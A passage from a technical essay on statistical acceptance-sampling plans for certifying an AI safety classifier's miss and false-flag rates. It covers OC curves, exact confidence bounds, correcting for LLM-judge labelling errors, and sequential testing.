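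*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) warns that calculating binomial coefficients directly can overflow a computer's standard number format for samples of more than roughly 1,000 cases, and uses the inverse of the beta distribution instead. When c is small, a simpler method is to find the probability of k errors by multiplying the probability of k − 1 errors by (n − k + 1)/k and by p/(1 − p).

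### The plan for misses

With levels of 1% and 5%, the search stops at c = 3:

| Misses allowed (c) | Smallest n | Passes at a 5% miss rate | Fails at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 77 | 9.7% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 105 | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 9.9% | 4.4% |

The service therefore tests 132 harmful cases and allows 3 misses. If the true miss rate is 1%, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 misses are 26.5%, 35.4%, 23.4% and 10.2%, so the classifier passes about 95.6% of the time. If it is 5%, they are 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.7% and 6.3%, and the classifier passes 9.9% of the time. The full OC curve looks like this:

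| True miss rate | Chance of passing (132, 3) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 4% | 22% |
| 5% | 9.9% |
| 6% | 4.0% |
| 8% | 0.5% |

To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a classifier with a miss rate close to 1%. A classifier with a 3% miss rate fails more often than it passes, even though 3% is well below the rejectable level.

Lowering the consumer's risk from 10% to 5% changes the plan to (181, 4), which needs 49 more harmful cases. Lowering it to 1% takes about 260 cases, with 5 misses allowed. A larger sample seems worthwhile for a serious kind of harm, at least if the harmful cases are available.

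A tester with only 100 harmful cases cannot meet both conditions and has to decide who bears the extra risk. If the test allows 1 miss, a classifier that misses 1% of harmful cases fails 26% of the time, and one that misses 5% passes 3.7% of the time. If the test allows 2 misses, these figures become 8% and 12%. Truett recommends showing decision makers such options side by side, with the cost of more testing, because the choice between them cannot be calculated.

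All of these figures assume independent cases, so 132 exchanges from a few sessions would not be enough.

### The plan for false flags

With levels of 0.05% and 0.2%, the search gets as far as c = 5, where the smallest sample is 4,636 harmless cases. Rounding up gives the plan (4,640, 5):

| True false-flag rate | Chance of passing (4,640, 5) |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 96.9% |
| 0.1% | 68% |
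| 0.15% | 31% |
| 0.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% |

The previous step, which allows 4 false flags in 3,995 cases, fails a classifier at the acceptable level 5.2% of the time, just over the 5% limit. A service that could accept the extra 0.2 percentage points would need about 640 fewer cases.

This plan needs 35 times as many cases as the one for misses, mostly because the rates are so much lower. What matters is the number of errors a bad classifier would be expected to make. At the rejectable level, the miss plan expects 6.6 errors and the false-flag plan 9.3. Getting 9.3 expected errors at a rate of 0.2% takes about 4,640 cases. If both levels were ten times lower, the plan would still allow about 5 errors but would need about 46,000 cases. (A later section deals with rates too low to test this way.)

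The sample is large, but the judge checks only the flagged exchanges, about two at the acceptable level and nine at the rejectable level.

### Passing both plans

A classifier must pass both plans to be certified, which makes a good classifier more likely to fail. The two samples are separate, so the probabilities multiply. A classifier at both acceptable levels passes with probability 0.956 × 0.969 = 0.926, so it fails about 7% of the time, even though each plan keeps the producer's risk below 5%. Replacing the miss plan with (158, 4) would reduce the overall failure rate to about 5% but require 26 more harmful cases.

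The consumer's side needs no similar correction, because a classifier with a 5% miss rate passes the miss plan at most 9.9% of the time, and having to pass the second plan as well can only lower its chance of getting a certificate. A classifier with both its miss rate and its false-flag rate at the rejectable levels passes both plans about 1% of the time. The classifier from the start of the example, with 5% misses and 0.1% false flags, passes both about 7% of the time.

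### Plans that allow no errors

The first row of the search table is tempting. Testing 45 harmful cases and allowing no misses gives the same consumer's risk as the plan (132, 3) with about a third of the sample. For such a plan the formula is simple enough for a pocket calculator:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \beta}{\log (1-p_2)}.$$

Zero-error plans have been popular for decades. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* traces part of this to MIL-STD-1916, a 1996 US military standard meant to push producers to improve quality. Car makers and drug companies favored these plans because they feared lawsuits, and a plan that tolerates no defects leaves no record of a company knowingly passing a defective item. Chirico (2018) describes an aerospace standard, AS9138, that adopted such plans on the claim that they shift attention from the producer's risk to the consumer's.

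The legal argument for zero-error plans has some force in AI safety too, because after a disaster nobody would want to explain a document that allowed three missed requests for help with a weapon. But the zero-error plan doesn't reduce the risk of passing a bad classifier, since one that misses 5% of harmful exchanges has a one in ten chance of passing either plan. SQC Online likewise says that zero-error plans in factories protect the consumer no better than other plans with the same rejectable level.

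The price is a high producer's risk:

| True miss rate | Passes (45, 0) | Passes (132, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 64% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 40% | 73% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

A classifier at the acceptable level fails the zero-error plan about 36% of the time. The zero-error plan also gives weaker protection above the rejectable level, where it passes a classifier with an 8% error rate more than four times as often as the plan that allows errors. It is stricter only below the rejectable level, where strictness does the least good. If the service also used a zero-error plan for false flags, it would need 1,151 harmless cases, and a classifier at the acceptable level for both kinds of error would fail about 64% of the time.

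A zero-error plan makes sense for an exceptionally good classifier. To pass (45, 0) 95% of the time, a classifier needs a miss rate of about 0.11%, or 1 in 880. Levinson, in the trade magazine Quality Digest, calls such plans viable when the supplier is extremely confident in its quality. *Comparing the cost of quality between C = 0 acceptance plans* argues that the choice should depend on total costs, including those of wrong decisions, not just inspection costs. For a safety classifier, a wrong decision can mean retraining a good system unnecessarily and keeping a worse one in service meanwhile. A single wrong label can also fail the classifier. I would use a zero-error plan only when harmful cases are very scarce or the service requires a miss rate near 0.1%.

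### The same test as a confidence bound

Recent AI papers rarely mention acceptance numbers. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate and certify the system if the bound is below a limit. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, do this for control software trained by reinforcement learning, and Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, do it for the share of attacks that a guard misses. Both use the exact one-sided bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With k errors in n cases, this bound is the error rate U at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly β:

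$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \beta.$$

This is the acceptance formula with U in place of p. The chance of seeing k or fewer errors falls as the true error rate rises, so U is at or below the rejectable level p₂ exactly when a classifier with error rate p₂ would produce k or fewer errors with probability β or less. Step 2 of the search imposes the same condition on c, so "accept if there are at most c errors" and "accept if the exact bound is at most p₂" are the same rule.

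For 132 cases and 90% confidence, the bounds work out as follows:

| Misses found | Exact upper bound | Decision at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | pass |
| 1 | 2.9% | pass |
| 2 | 4.0% | pass |
| 3 | 4.99% | pass |
| 4 | 6.0% | fail |

GS and colleagues list the smallest sample that keeps the bound under 5% for a given number of failures. Their figures for 0 to 3 failures are 45, 77, 105 and 132, which match the search table above.

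A bound alone does not determine the producer's risk. All four samples satisfy the 5% limit, and only the acceptable level gives a reason to prefer 132 cases to 45. It would also be a mistake to test 45 cases and move up to 77, 105 and then 132 whenever there is one miss too many. This would give a classifier with a 5% miss rate four chances to pass, and it would pass about 20% of the time. GS and colleagues suggest adding cases adaptively while a pass still looks feasible, without adjusting the bound for this. Plans with several stages need their own calculation.

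### Why the normal approximation fails

Many people learn a simpler confidence bound, the Wald bound, which treats the error count as if it followed a bell curve. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate:

$$\hat p + 1.28\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The factor 1.28 corresponds to one-sided confidence of 90%. When the classifier makes no errors, the observed rate is zero, which makes the standard error and the bound zero too. If it misses none of ten harmful cases, this formula gives an upper bound of 0% on the miss rate, whereas the exact bound is about 21%.

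The approximation is also inaccurate when there are only a few errors. For 4 misses in 132 cases, the Wald bound is 4.9%, so a tester using it would allow 4 misses instead of 3. A classifier with a 5% miss rate would then pass 20.6% of the time, twice the risk the service agreed to. The binomial distribution is lopsided near zero, and a lucky sample with few errors lowers both the observed rate and the apparent uncertainty around it. GS and colleagues reject the method for this reason. It works much better with dozens of errors, but safety tests rarely have that many, and a computer can do the exact calculation almost instantly.

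### When the two levels are close together

The sample grows quickly as the acceptable level approaches the rejectable one. Here the rejectable miss rate stays at 5% and the risks at 5% and 10%:

| Acceptable miss rate | n | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 105 | 2 |
| 1% | 132 | 3 |
| 2% | 306 | 10 |
| 3% | 807 | 32 |
| 4% | about 3,670 | 166 |

The normal approximation is useful for seeing why. It gives

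$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_2-p_1}\right)^2,$$

so the sample depends on the square of the gap between the levels. Halving the gap would multiply n by four if nothing else changed. From 3% to 4% the factor is about four and a half, because a higher acceptable level also means more random variation. The formula gives 3,620 cases for the last row, which is close, but only 77 for the second row, which is far too few. It is good enough for a first budget, and the exact search should supply the final plan.

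In an example from FAO's guidance, a customer is willing to use discoloured milk powder if no more than 20% of it is affected. Protecting the manufacturer at an acceptable level of 5% takes 38 samples, at 10% it takes 109, and at 15% it takes 500. The guidance uses 10%, because 5% would be too strict for powder that is still usable and 500 samples are too many to evaluate. Similarly, a developer whose classifier misses 3% of harmful exchanges can ask the service for a plan that usually passes it, but the test will then need 807 harmful cases instead of 132.

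### Several kinds of harm

If the service needs to catch several kinds of harm, each kind needs its own plan. Under a single plan for the pooled cases, a classifier could pass while missing most requests about weapons if it caught nearly all the fraud. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, shows that with any weighted average, one system can score better than another and still do worse on the part that matters most. Lonkar's remedy is a separate limit for each critical type of error, which success elsewhere cannot offset.

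The difficulty is that good classifiers now have more ways to fail. Suppose the service uses the plan (132, 3) for every category and the classifier misses exactly 1% in each:

| Categories | Harmful cases needed | Chance of passing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 96% |
| 5 | 660 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,320 | 64% |
| 14 | 1,848 | 53% |

With 14 categories, the number that Iris Content Guard uses, a classifier that is acceptable in every category fails almost half the time. FAO recommends lowering the producer's risk of each plan so that the overall risk stays reasonable. For ten categories, the plan (209, 6) fails a classifier with a 1% error rate only about 0.5% of the time, so ten such plans together fail it about 5% of the time. They require 2,090 harmful cases instead of 1,320. FAO advises doing this only among similar characteristics. A service might reasonably group related kinds of fraud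 this way but leave out a category such as biological weapons.

As with misses and false flags, requiring a pass in every category doesn't raise the consumer's risk. A classifier that misses 5% of requests about weapons still has to pass the weapons plan to be accepted, however well it does in other categories.

This changes if the service certifies whichever categories happen to pass. If a classifier is at the rejectable level in all ten, there is about a 65% chance that at least one category passes by luck and is wrongly certified. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the consumer's risk by the number of claims. With ten categories, each plan would get a consumer's risk of 1%, which takes about 260 cases. GS and colleagues use the correction because they certify each operating condition separately. In one experiment, they tested a simulated car under twelve combinations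 of delay and noise, with 10,000 runs each. The control software passed under seven combinations and failed under five.

Choosing the best of several classifiers on the same test cases also raises the chance of passing a bad one. Jawad and colleagues turn a general-purpose language model into a guard by writing instructions for it, and their simpler method tests 20 versions of the instructions. One of their datasets had 149 attacks for certification. They set a limit of 10% misses and a total risk of 10% that a version above that limit would pass. Under those terms, a single version chosen in advance could miss up to 9 attacks and pass, but after the correction for 20 versions, each could miss only 5. No version passed on that dataset at that limit, and the method certified no version in four of the team's twelve prompt-injection settings.

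A second method, which rewrites the instructions using restricted feedback from the test, found a certifiable version in all twelve. It also certified a version on 49 of 50 random splits of another dataset, where the limit on the miss rate was 20%. All 49 stayed under the limit on fresh test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee was only about 90%, so the method is conservative, and versions that barely meet the limit are unlikely to be certified.

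### What the certificate should state

A pass is hard to interpret without the plan behind it. "Passed with at most 3 misses" could describe a test of 132 cases or of 30. For the chat service, the core of a certificate might look like this:

| | Misses | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level | 1% or lower | 0.05% or lower |
| Rejectable level | 5% or higher | 0.2% or higher |
| Producer's risk | at most 5% | at most 5% |
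| Consumer's risk | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Plan (n, c) | (132, 3) | (4,640, 5) |
| Errors found | 2 | 3 |
| Exact 90% upper bound | 4.0% | 0.14% |
| Population | Harmful exchanges from October's traffic, one per session | Random harmless exchanges from October's traffic |
| Score threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score threshold has to be the same in both columns. The certificate should also identify the version of the classifier, the judge and the rule for what counts as an error, because changing any of them could change the result.

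The certificate should describe the population in detail, listing both the kinds of cases in the sample and the kinds left out. Levy and Perl allow a system to be certified for part of its intended range if the rest is marked as uncertified. A chat service could, for example, mark languages in which it has too few harmful cases as uncertified.

The levels and the plan should be dated before the test. Lonkar insists on fixing limits before anyone looks at the results, and on refusing approval if no setting meets them all. Without the date, a reader can't tell whether the service chose a limit of 3 misses because of the two risks or because the classifier had just missed 3.

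Each of the two upper bounds has 90% confidence on its own. To be 90% confident in both at once, the service can calculate each at 95%, which raises them to about 4.7% and 0.17%. The certificate should report the errors found as a count, "2 of 132", rather than as "98.5% recall", because a classifier that really misses 4% of harmful exchanges would do that well or better about one time in ten.

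## Correcting for errors in the labels

The plans so far leave out the judge's own mistakes, which can easily outnumber the classifier's errors when those are rare.

A judge can make two kinds of error. In the test for misses, both involve exchanges that the classifier let through. The judge overlooks an error if it labels a harmful exchange harmless, and makes a false report if it labels a harmless one harmful.

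### How the judge bends the OC curve

Let p be the true error rate. Let T be the share of the classifier's errors that the judge reports (the judge's true positive rate), and F the share of correct decisions that it wrongly reports as errors (its false positive rate). The judge then reports an error with probability

$$p_{\text{obs}} = pT + (1-p)F = F + (T-F)\,p.$$

*Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives the same formula for factory inspectors. To get the real OC curve, the tester substitutes the observed rate for p in the binomial formula.

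Suppose the judge detects 90% of errors and wrongly reports 2% of correct decisions. The observed rate is then 2% plus 0.88 times the true rate, which changes the plan (132, 3) for misses a great deal:

| True miss rate | Observed miss rate | Passes with a perfect judge | Passes with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 95.6% | 47% |
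| 2% | 3.8% | 73% | 26% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 44% | 13% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

A flawless classifier now fails 27% of the time, and one at the acceptable level fails more often than it passes. The consumer's risk falls to 2.8%, but only because the test now fails classifiers of every quality more often. The test also separates good classifiers from bad ones less well. The chance of passing used to drop by 86 percentage points between true miss rates of 1% and 5%, and now drops by 44.

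A judge that overlooks some errors but reports no false ones makes the classifier look better than it is. With T at 90%, a 5% miss rate appears to be 4.5%, and the consumer's risk rises from 9.9% to 15%.

If the tester knows T and F, they can correct the plan by running the usual search with the observed levels, 2.9% and 6.4%. This gives (294, 13), which needs more than twice as many harmful cases as the original plan. The corrected plan also depends on the judge's error rates being exactly as assumed. If the judge makes no false reports, a classifier with a 5% miss rate passes about 55% of the time, because the 13 allowed errors include room for false reports.

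Having a person recheck every error that the judge reports usually takes less work. For a classifier at the acceptable level, that means about four exchanges out of 132. If the person removes all the false reports, the only labelling mistakes left are the errors the judge missed, and the plan (147, 3) returns both risks to their original levels. The person should not know what the judge decided, so the tester has to mix in some exchanges that the judge did not report. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases human labels towards that verdict.

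The test for false flags already works much like this, because the judge sees only flagged exchanges and can't make false reports about the rest. But the judge can still overlook false flags. If it misses 10% of them, the consumer's risk of the plan (4,640, 5) rises from 9.9% to about 16%.

### When false reports outnumber real errors

Solving the formula for p gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper:

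$$\hat p = \frac{r - F}{T - F},$$

where r is the share of decisions that the judge reported as errors. At a true error rate of 0.1%, 10,000 decisions contain ten errors. The judge reports nine of them, along with about 200 correct decisions. As in measuring prevalence with the classifier, a small mistake about F can ruin the result: 0.1 percentage points would shift the corrected rate by about 0.11 points, more than the whole true error rate.

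The tester therefore needs a very precise value of F, which takes many correct decisions labelled by people:

| Desired margin on the true error rate (95% confidence) | Human-labelled correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| ±1 percentage point | about 970 |
| ±0.5 points | about 3,900 |
| ±0.1 points | about 97,000 |

People could estimate a true rate of 0.1% to within 0.1 percentage points from about 3,800 labels without using a model judge. Calibrating the judge would take 25 times as much human work.

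Real calibration sets are far smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge much like the one above to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On human-labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly reported 3 of 94 others as similar. The second result is consistent with a false-report rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so a classifier with a true error rate of 5% could have an observed rate anywhere from about 5% to 13%. The paper correctly carried this uncertainty into its final intervals.

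With fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used only three labels to estimate one of the judge's two rates on a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that had a recall of about 20% and reported no failures in one batch. The paper argues that a reported rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without human labels. That is true if the recall, T, is unknown. If T were known to be 20%, no reports in 132 cases would still give a 90% upper bound of about 8.6% on the true rate. But the paper measured recall by type of failure and the reported rate by turn of the conversation, so its 20% can't be used in the formula.

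### A test that allows for calibration error

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-fail test. In the notation used here, with p₂ for the rejectable level and β for the consumer's risk, it works as follows:

1. People label a small set of decisions as correct or wrong, and the judge labels the same set. Comparing the two gives estimates of T and F.
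2. The tester converts the rejectable level into the rate the judge would report, p₂′ = F + (T − F)p₂.
3. The judge alone labels a large set of n decisions and reports errors in a share r of them.
4. The system passes if r is below the critical value

$$p_2' - z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{p_2'(1-p_2')}{n}+\frac{p_2^2\,T(1-T)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p_2)^2\,F(1-F)}{m_0}}.$$

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of errors and correct decisions in the human-labelled set, and z_β is 1.28 for a consumer's risk of 10%. The first term under the root accounts for sampling error in the large set. The other two account for uncertainty about T and F. They grow as the human-labelled set shrinks, which makes the test stricter.

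Suppose the judge detects 45 of 50 known errors, wrongly reports 9 of 450 correct decisions, and then labels 10,000 new cases. At a rejectable level of 5%, p₂′ is 6.4% and the critical value is about 5.5%. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about F, so increasing the judge labels from 10,000 to a million would shrink the safety margin only from 0.90 to 0.85 percentage points. If T and F were known exactly, 10,000 labels would give a margin of 0.31 points. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap" and prove that it remains no matter how many cases the judge labels. Only more human labels, or reliable outside knowledge of T and F, can narrow it.

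*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way of dividing the human labels to get the shortest confidence interval. For this judge and a 5% limit, the best split by the formula above is about nine correct decisions for every known error, as in the example.

The judge is only worth using if this test passes good systems more often than a test on the human labels alone. For large samples, with the human-labelled set drawn at random, Feng and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

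$$(T-F)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{p_2^2\,T(1-T)}{p}+\frac{(1-p_2)^2F(1-F)}{1-p}\right].$$

For a classifier at the chat service's acceptable level of 1%, with a rejectable level of 5%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.1, so the judge makes the test worse. Even a judge with no false reports would have to detect more than 96% of errors to be useful. But if the system fails 15% of the time and the limit is 25%, the right side is 0.40 and the same judge helps.

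The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* are much closer to the second case. The simulations used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. *Noisy but Valid* also tested small language models as classifiers of toxic comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and hate speech (Hate Speech Offensive), and the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B (SafeRLHF). The hate speech classifier in the worked examples was wrong 41% of the time. Throughout, the risk of passing a bad system stayed near or below the intended 5%, and good judges gave the test considerably more power than human labels alone. This advantage disappeared in simulations with a judge that detected 95% of errors but wrongly reported half of the correct decisions as errors. These results support the method for systems that fail often, but they don't show that it works for safety classifiers with error rates around 1%.

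In practice, the test for misses is also limited by how few harmful exchanges the chat service has. At 100 a day, 10,000 would take 100 days to occur, and using a model to label them cheaply would not shorten that time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the human estimate directly, without estimating T and F. Let h be the error rate that people found in the small set, r_h the rate that the judge reported in the same set, and r the rate that it reported in the large set. The estimate is

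$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(r - r_h).$$

If the judge finds a higher error rate in the small set than in the large one, the small set probably contained unusually many errors, so the formula lowers the human estimate. The weight λ determines how much the judge's results affect the estimate, with no effect at λ = 0. The original method sets λ to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses the value that gives the smallest variance.

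Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their variance formulas also show when a judge saves human work. The table applies them to the judge with 90% detection and 2% false reports, with unlimited judge labels. Each figure is the number of human labels needed for a given precision, divided by the number needed without a judge:

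| True error rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 20 | 0.96 |

All three methods save labels at 5%, but at 0.1% the first two are far worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ avoids this only by giving the judge almost no weight.

In the tests by Feng and colleagues, PPI usually had more power than their own method, especially with poor judges, though it did not outperform testing with a judge whose error rates were known. They accept their method's lower power because the tester can use estimates of T and F to see what is wrong with a judge and decide whether to replace it.

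Another advantage of knowing T and F is that a tester can in principle reuse the Rogan–Gladen calibration for other models, whereas the PPI calibration depends on the model under test (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Reuse requires T and F to stay the same, which is doubtful for successive versions of a safety classifier. A better version misses only the subtler attacks, which the judge is also more likely to overlook.

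### Too few errors for the normal approximation

Feng and colleagues claim that their test controls the risk of passing a bad system in finite samples, but their theorem bounds this risk only by the chosen level plus a remainder of unstated size that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. The test's critical value also relies on the normal approximation, which fails when there are few errors, as it did for the Wald bound.

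Suppose a judge detects 90% of errors and makes no false reports, and 200 human-labelled cases include ten errors. The judge has a 35% chance of detecting all ten. If it does, the tester estimates T as 100% and F as zero, so both calibration terms in the formula are zero. With 10,000 judge labels and an intended risk of 5%, the critical value is then about 4.6%. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% has an observed rate of 4.5% on average, so in that case it passes about three quarters of the time. Overall, the test passes this bad classifier about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

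According to the paper, the approximation may lose precision with fewer than five calibration cases or when failures are rare, and exact Clopper–Pearson bounds could be used instead. In this example, the exact 95% lower bound on T is 74%, so the tester would have to assume that a 5% error rate could appear as 3.7%. They would also have to split the allowed risk between this bound and the test.

PPI++ has the same weakness in the form that Feng and colleagues tested. If people find no errors in the small set they label, the estimated weight, error rate and standard error are all zero, and the system passes regardless of the judge's labels. With 20 human labels, a system with a true error rate of 5% passes this way 36% of the time.

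A small calibration set can also give a misleading estimate by chance. Two of the paper's examples use the same classifier and judge, each with 25 human labels, but the estimated false-report rate is 53% in one and zero in the other. The 53% estimate led the test to pass a classifier that should have failed.

For error rates as low as the chat service's, an exact plan with human labels is the safer choice.

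### Majority and unanimity among several judges

Using several judges may reduce labelling errors, depending on how their verdicts are combined. Maisano and colleagues calculated OC curves for five hypothetical inspectors who all check the same three garments from a lot of 15, with one defect allowed. Under a majority rule, the curve stayed close to that of a perfect inspector, even when inspectors overlooked up to 45% of defects and wrongly rejected up to 30% of good garments. Under a unanimity rule, where a garment counts as good only if all five inspectors approve it, the test was far too severe unless the inspectors made very few mistakes.

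If five judges each detect 90% of errors and wrongly report 2% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote detects 99.1% of errors and makes almost no false reports. The plan (132, 3) then works nearly as designed. If one judge's report is enough to count a decision as an error, the false-report rate rises to 9.6%, and even a flawless classifier almost never passes.

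The majority rule works this well only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Maisano and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their model, because inspectors may all tend to misjudge the same type of flaw. If half of each judge's mistakes come from cases that mislead all five, the majority still makes false reports about 1% of the time, and a classifier with a 1% miss rate passes about 75% of the time instead of 95.6%.

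Language models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel should have reached about 94% on the main dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. By Kohli's measure, the nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the loss. These were ordinary language tasks on which people often disagree, so the figures may differ for harmful content, but a tester should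 not assume that models from different companies are independent.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of seven models that checked answers to reasoning questions. On the balanced half of the benchmark, ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

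Agreement between ratings is also a poor substitute for human labels. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from how consistently it answers, assuming that repeated ratings are independent. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings because it counted consistent mistakes as correct answers. A version that allowed for correlation did much better, but it still failed when the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

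### Acceptance sampling of the labels themselves

A tester can also check the labels by acceptance sampling before using them. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian, Kirchner and Nair, 2024) proposed this method for datasets. An expert inspects a sample from each batch of labels, and a failed batch goes back to the annotators.

One study simulated acceptance sampling on two datasets whose label errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, which is news text with names marked, 6.4% of sentences contained an error, and the plans rejected almost every sample. In IMDB, which is film reviews, 2.0% of labels were wrong, and plans with levels of 2% and 5% accepted most samples. With stricter levels of 1% and 3%, a plan for CoNLL required 585 checks, while estimating the error rate to within one percentage point required between 803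 and 1,389. This comparison slightly favours acceptance sampling, because a pass-fail decision gives less information than an estimate. The method also assumes that the expert checking the labels is always right, so it doesn't correct for the expert's own errors.

The methods for model judges from 2025 and 2026 correct the final result for wrong labels, whereas Klie and his co-authors try to keep bad labels out. Both can be useful in one test, but the limit on wrong labels has to be much stricter than the limit on the classifier's errors. A batch of labels that passes a plan with levels of 1% and 5% may contain as many wrong labels as the classifier is allowed misses. With levels of 0.1% and 0.5%, an expert would have to check about 1,335 labels, and the batch would pass only if at most three were wrong.

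That is worthwhile for a large test set that the service will use repeatedly. For a single test with 132 harmful cases, two people can read all of them and settle their disagreements before anyone sees the classifier's results.

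## Testing in stages and testing again

Labelled harmful cases are scarce, so it helps if a test can stop early. Unused cases also stay secret and can be used in a later attempt. A fixed plan already lets the tester stop early once a classifier has failed. Under the plan (132, 3), that happens at the fourth miss, and stopping there changes neither risk. Stopping early to pass a classifier is harder, because the plan has to account for the extra chance of passing by luck.

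### Double sampling

In double sampling, the tester draws a second sample only if the first one leaves the result open. *Attribute Sampling Plans* doesn't give the smallest such plan for the chat service's miss rates of 1% and 5%, but a table titled *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2* suggests two samples of about 70. By the binomial formula, 69 each is enough:

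1. Test 69 harmful cases. Accept the classifier if it misses none, and reject it if it misses four or more.
2. If it misses one, two or three, test another 69. Accept if the two samples together contain at most three misses.

A classifier with a 1% miss rate passes at the first step 50% of the time and at the second 45%, about 95% in total. One with a 5% miss rate passes at the first step 2.9% of the time and at the second 6.6%, or 9.5% in total. The plan therefore keeps both risks within the agreed limits. It is nearly the same as testing 138 cases and allowing three misses, except that a classifier with no misses in the first half passes without further testing.

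*Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a larger plan for the same two levels, with two samples of 88, and another with up to six samples of 46. More stages lower the average number of cases tested but require more bookkeeping. According to the chapter, testing in stages is impractical when each result takes days, as in food microbiology. This limit matters little for a classifier, which returns results in seconds once people have labelled the cases.

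ISO (2017) has a simpler rule. A lot passes if the first sample contains no defects and fails if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, the lot passes only if a second sample contains none. With two samples of equal size, the rule works only if the rejectable level is about twelve times the acceptable one, so it doesn't suit the chat service.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, took the idea to its limit with a test that can stop after any case. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) keeps a running score of how much better a 5% miss rate explains the results than a 1% miss rate does. With α for the producer's risk of 5% and β for the consumer's risk of 10%, it works like this:

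1. Start the score at zero.
2. If the classifier misses a case, add ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609, because a miss is five times as likely at a 5% miss rate as at 1%.
3. If it catches the case, add ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041, because a catch is slightly less likely at 5%.
4. Accept the classifier when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.251 or below.
5. Reject it when the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.890 or above.
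6. Otherwise, test another case.

A single catch is weak evidence, but after 55 in a row the score reaches −2.268, the test ends, and the classifier is accepted. Each miss delays acceptance by about 40 cases. If the classifier misses two of the first nine cases, the test ends and it is rejected.

| Misses so far | Accept at case | Reject if the latest miss came by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
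| 1 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 135 | 9 |
| 3 | 175 | 49 |
| 4 | 215 | 90 |

Wald's formula for the average length of the test gives about 81 cases for a classifier at the acceptable level, compared with 132 in the fixed plan. The formula assumes that the score lands exactly on a boundary, but it usually goes a little past. An exact calculation gives about 85 cases, with risks of about 3% for the producer and 10% for the consumer.

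The next table compares the average number of cases under the three plans, if the tester always stops once a fail is certain:

| True miss rate | Fixed plan (132, 3) | Double plan (69 + 69) | SPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 131 | 102 | 85 |
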